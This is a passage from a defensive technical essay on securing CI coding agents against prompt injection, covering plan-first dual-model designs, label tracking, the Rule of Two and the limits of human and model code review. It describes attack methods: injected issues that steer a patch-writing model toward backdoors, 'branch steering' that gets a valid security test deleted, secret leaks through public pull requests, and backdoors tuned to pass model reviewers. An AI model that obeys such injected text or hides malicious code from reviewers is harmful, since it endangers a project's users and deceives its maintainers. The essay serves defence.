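1. A planning model reads only the maintainers' request. It decides to fetch the test output and the stranger's issue, obtain a patch, and open a draft pull request.
2. A second model, which has no tools, reads the untrusted material and writes the patch.
3. Ordinary code stores the patch under a name such as `patch` and records the labels of everything that went into it. The planning model can refer to the patch by name but never reads it.
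4. Before opening the pull request, the code checks the patch's labels against the maintainers' policy.

The planning model has already fixed the sequence of actions, so the issue can't add a step that closes other issues or searches for a token. If the second model has read the private sample, the patch is labeled private, and a secrecy rule like the one GitHub Next describes would keep it out of a public pull request.

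The patch can still contain malicious code. According to *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025), the model without tools is still open to prompt injection and can produce output that the attacker controls, which in this example is the patch. A policy that rejects untrusted data would block the patch, but the maintainers asked for one based on a stranger's report. They would have to allow untrusted patches in drafts, which is a form of endorsement.

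An attacker may also be able to choose among steps that the planning model has approved. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) calls this "branch steering". Suppose the plan is to repair the code if a test has found a real bug and otherwise propose removing the test. A stranger's issue could cause the second model to misclassify a valid security test as out of date. The agent would then follow its approved plan and propose deleting the test.

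Setting the plan in advance also makes programming harder. According to *Twin Agent* (2026), such designs are less suited to software engineering because the agent has to keep inspecting feedback and changing its strategy. The repair agent may not learn until its third attempt that the fault is in a different file. The planning model could allow for many such changes, but each one gives untrusted data another choice to influence.

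Later systems try to recover some of this flexibility. In *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026), a model that has read untrusted data may still call tools, and the labels determine which calls the system permits. *SPA* (2026), a system for agents that save results between requests, checks a complete plan before any tool runs and keeps labels on the saved results.

Labels can also spread too far. If every output inherits the labels of every input, harmless results soon get labeled private and untrusted, which researchers call label creep. The method in *Sightline* (2026) estimates which inputs actually influenced an output and removes the other labels. Under a policy that blocks any consequential action carrying an untrusted label, none of the 34 attack calls in its test got through. But the method failed to keep the labels on a small share of the attacks' data flows, so an attacker might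 find a case where it wrongly removes one. The same policy would block the draft pull request whenever the stranger's report had influenced the patch.

The usual benchmark makes it hard to tell how much security these systems add. *Language-Based Agent Control* compares its system with CaMeL on AgentDojo's simulated Slack workplace, but every model tested resisted all 105 attacks even with the policies turned off, so the policies had no successful attacks to prevent. A useful test for CI would need attacks that still work on current models, including bug reports that ask for plausible but dangerous code.

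### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Maintainers can prevent many leaks without tracking labels. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warns against giving one agent access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send information out. Removing any one of these stops an attacker from stealing data through the agent. One of his examples is an attack on GitHub's tool server for agents. The server could read public issues and private repositories, and create pull requests that exposed what it had read.

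The easiest remedy for the failing test is for a maintainer to replace the customer's private file with an invented one that triggers the same bug. The agent then has nothing private to leak, and the maintainers don't have to judge whether a patch contains a disguised secret. This also removes the case in which Proposition 1 is most troublesome.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends the idea beyond data theft. Unless a person or another reliable check supervises it, an agent should have no more than two of three properties within a session: it processes untrusted input, it can access private data or sensitive systems, and it can change something or communicate externally. Applied to agents in CI, the rule gives these results:

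| Agent | Untrusted input | Private data or sensitive access | Changes or communicates | May run unsupervised? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels issue 812 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Repairs public code from a stranger's report | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Does the same using a private file | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Repairs private code from maintainers' reports only | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The rule treats the labeling agent and the agent that repairs public code alike, although a bad label is trivial and a backdoor could reach every user of the project. Maintainers might reasonably count the source code of a popular package as a sensitive system, in which case the repair agent would need supervision. Meta presents the rule as a supplement to least privilege and acknowledges that it doesn't cover some harmful results of prompt injection, such as misinformation in an agent's answer. The rule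 also doesn't cover misleading code reviews like those in GitInject.

The risk can also span sessions. If one agent reads a private file and writes notes, and another reads those notes along with a stranger's issue before posting publicly, neither agent's settings show the full risk. Maintainers have to apply the rule across all the agents and jobs that exchange text, including through saved notes and files.

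### What human reviewers miss

In both cases, a person can make the final decision about whether to accept the agent's work. A draft pull request suits this because the patch does nothing to the project until somebody merges it. Human approval is much weaker against leaks, because anyone can read a secret in a public pull request before a reviewer sees it. To prevent that, a person would have to approve the text before the proxy posts it.

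People don't always look closely at what they approve. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% said they often approved at least one kind of agent action, such as running a command, without close review. Developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices did this more often than those who didn't, so awareness alone doesn't prevent it. The respondents were volunteers reporting their own behavior, and they may not represent maintainers of CI systems.

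Reviewers may also relax as they see more of an agent's work. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who had repeatedly reviewed agents' pull requests on GitHub. Between the first and last tenths of their reviews, the approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, and comments on specific lines fell by 22%. The approval rate for human pull requests in the same projects fell over a similar period.

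Yu and colleagues think habituation explains this better than justified trust, but they didn't measure the code's quality. If the agents were improving, even fully attentive reviewers would have approved more patches and found less to comment on. The study gives maintainers a reason to watch for declining scrutiny but doesn't establish that scrutiny declined.

Reviewers overlook security problems even without habituation. Earlier research summarized in *SeRe* (2026) found that only 1% of review comments on the Chromium browser concerned security, and that reviewers often missed common web vulnerabilities such as SQL injection. *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) reports that reviewers often merged agents' patches that contained recurring security weaknesses while rejecting others over minor issues.

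There is some evidence that reviewers are cautious about agents' security-related pull requests. *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026) reports that these wait longer for review and are less likely to be merged than agents' other pull requests. But a backdoor in a fix for an ordinary test wouldn't look security-related, so it might not get this extra attention.

Maintainers can ask another model to help review changes. In *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested eight recent models on 265 real changes to projects such as Firefox and OpenSSL. Nearly all of the changes had introduced a vulnerability that nobody reported until after the merge. The models each found between 32.5% and 78.1% of the flaws, with Grok 4.6 and GPT-6 Sol doing best, and all eight missed the same 23.

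These models would be valuable reviewers, since they found many flaws that got past the projects' own checks. The benchmark can't show whether they are better than people overall, because it leaves out the flaws that human reviewers caught before merging. In 68% of their misses, the models raised a concern about the right file but gave the wrong explanation. A maintainer who investigated that explanation and found nothing might dismiss the warning. The flaws in the benchmark were accidental, whereas an attacker can hide one deliberately and test the patch against the same models first.

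Maintainers can make review easier by limiting the size of the patch and the files it may change. They can also use provenance to guide the reviewer rather than to block the patch, by having the proxy list every untrusted text the agent read. The reviewer can then compare the stranger's requests with what the failing test requires. In the attacks Trad and colleagues tested, the malicious code usually had no necessary connection to the bug. A reviewer who asks why a repair to date parsing adds a new way of hashing passwords is more likely to catch malicious code than one who checks only that the tests pass.
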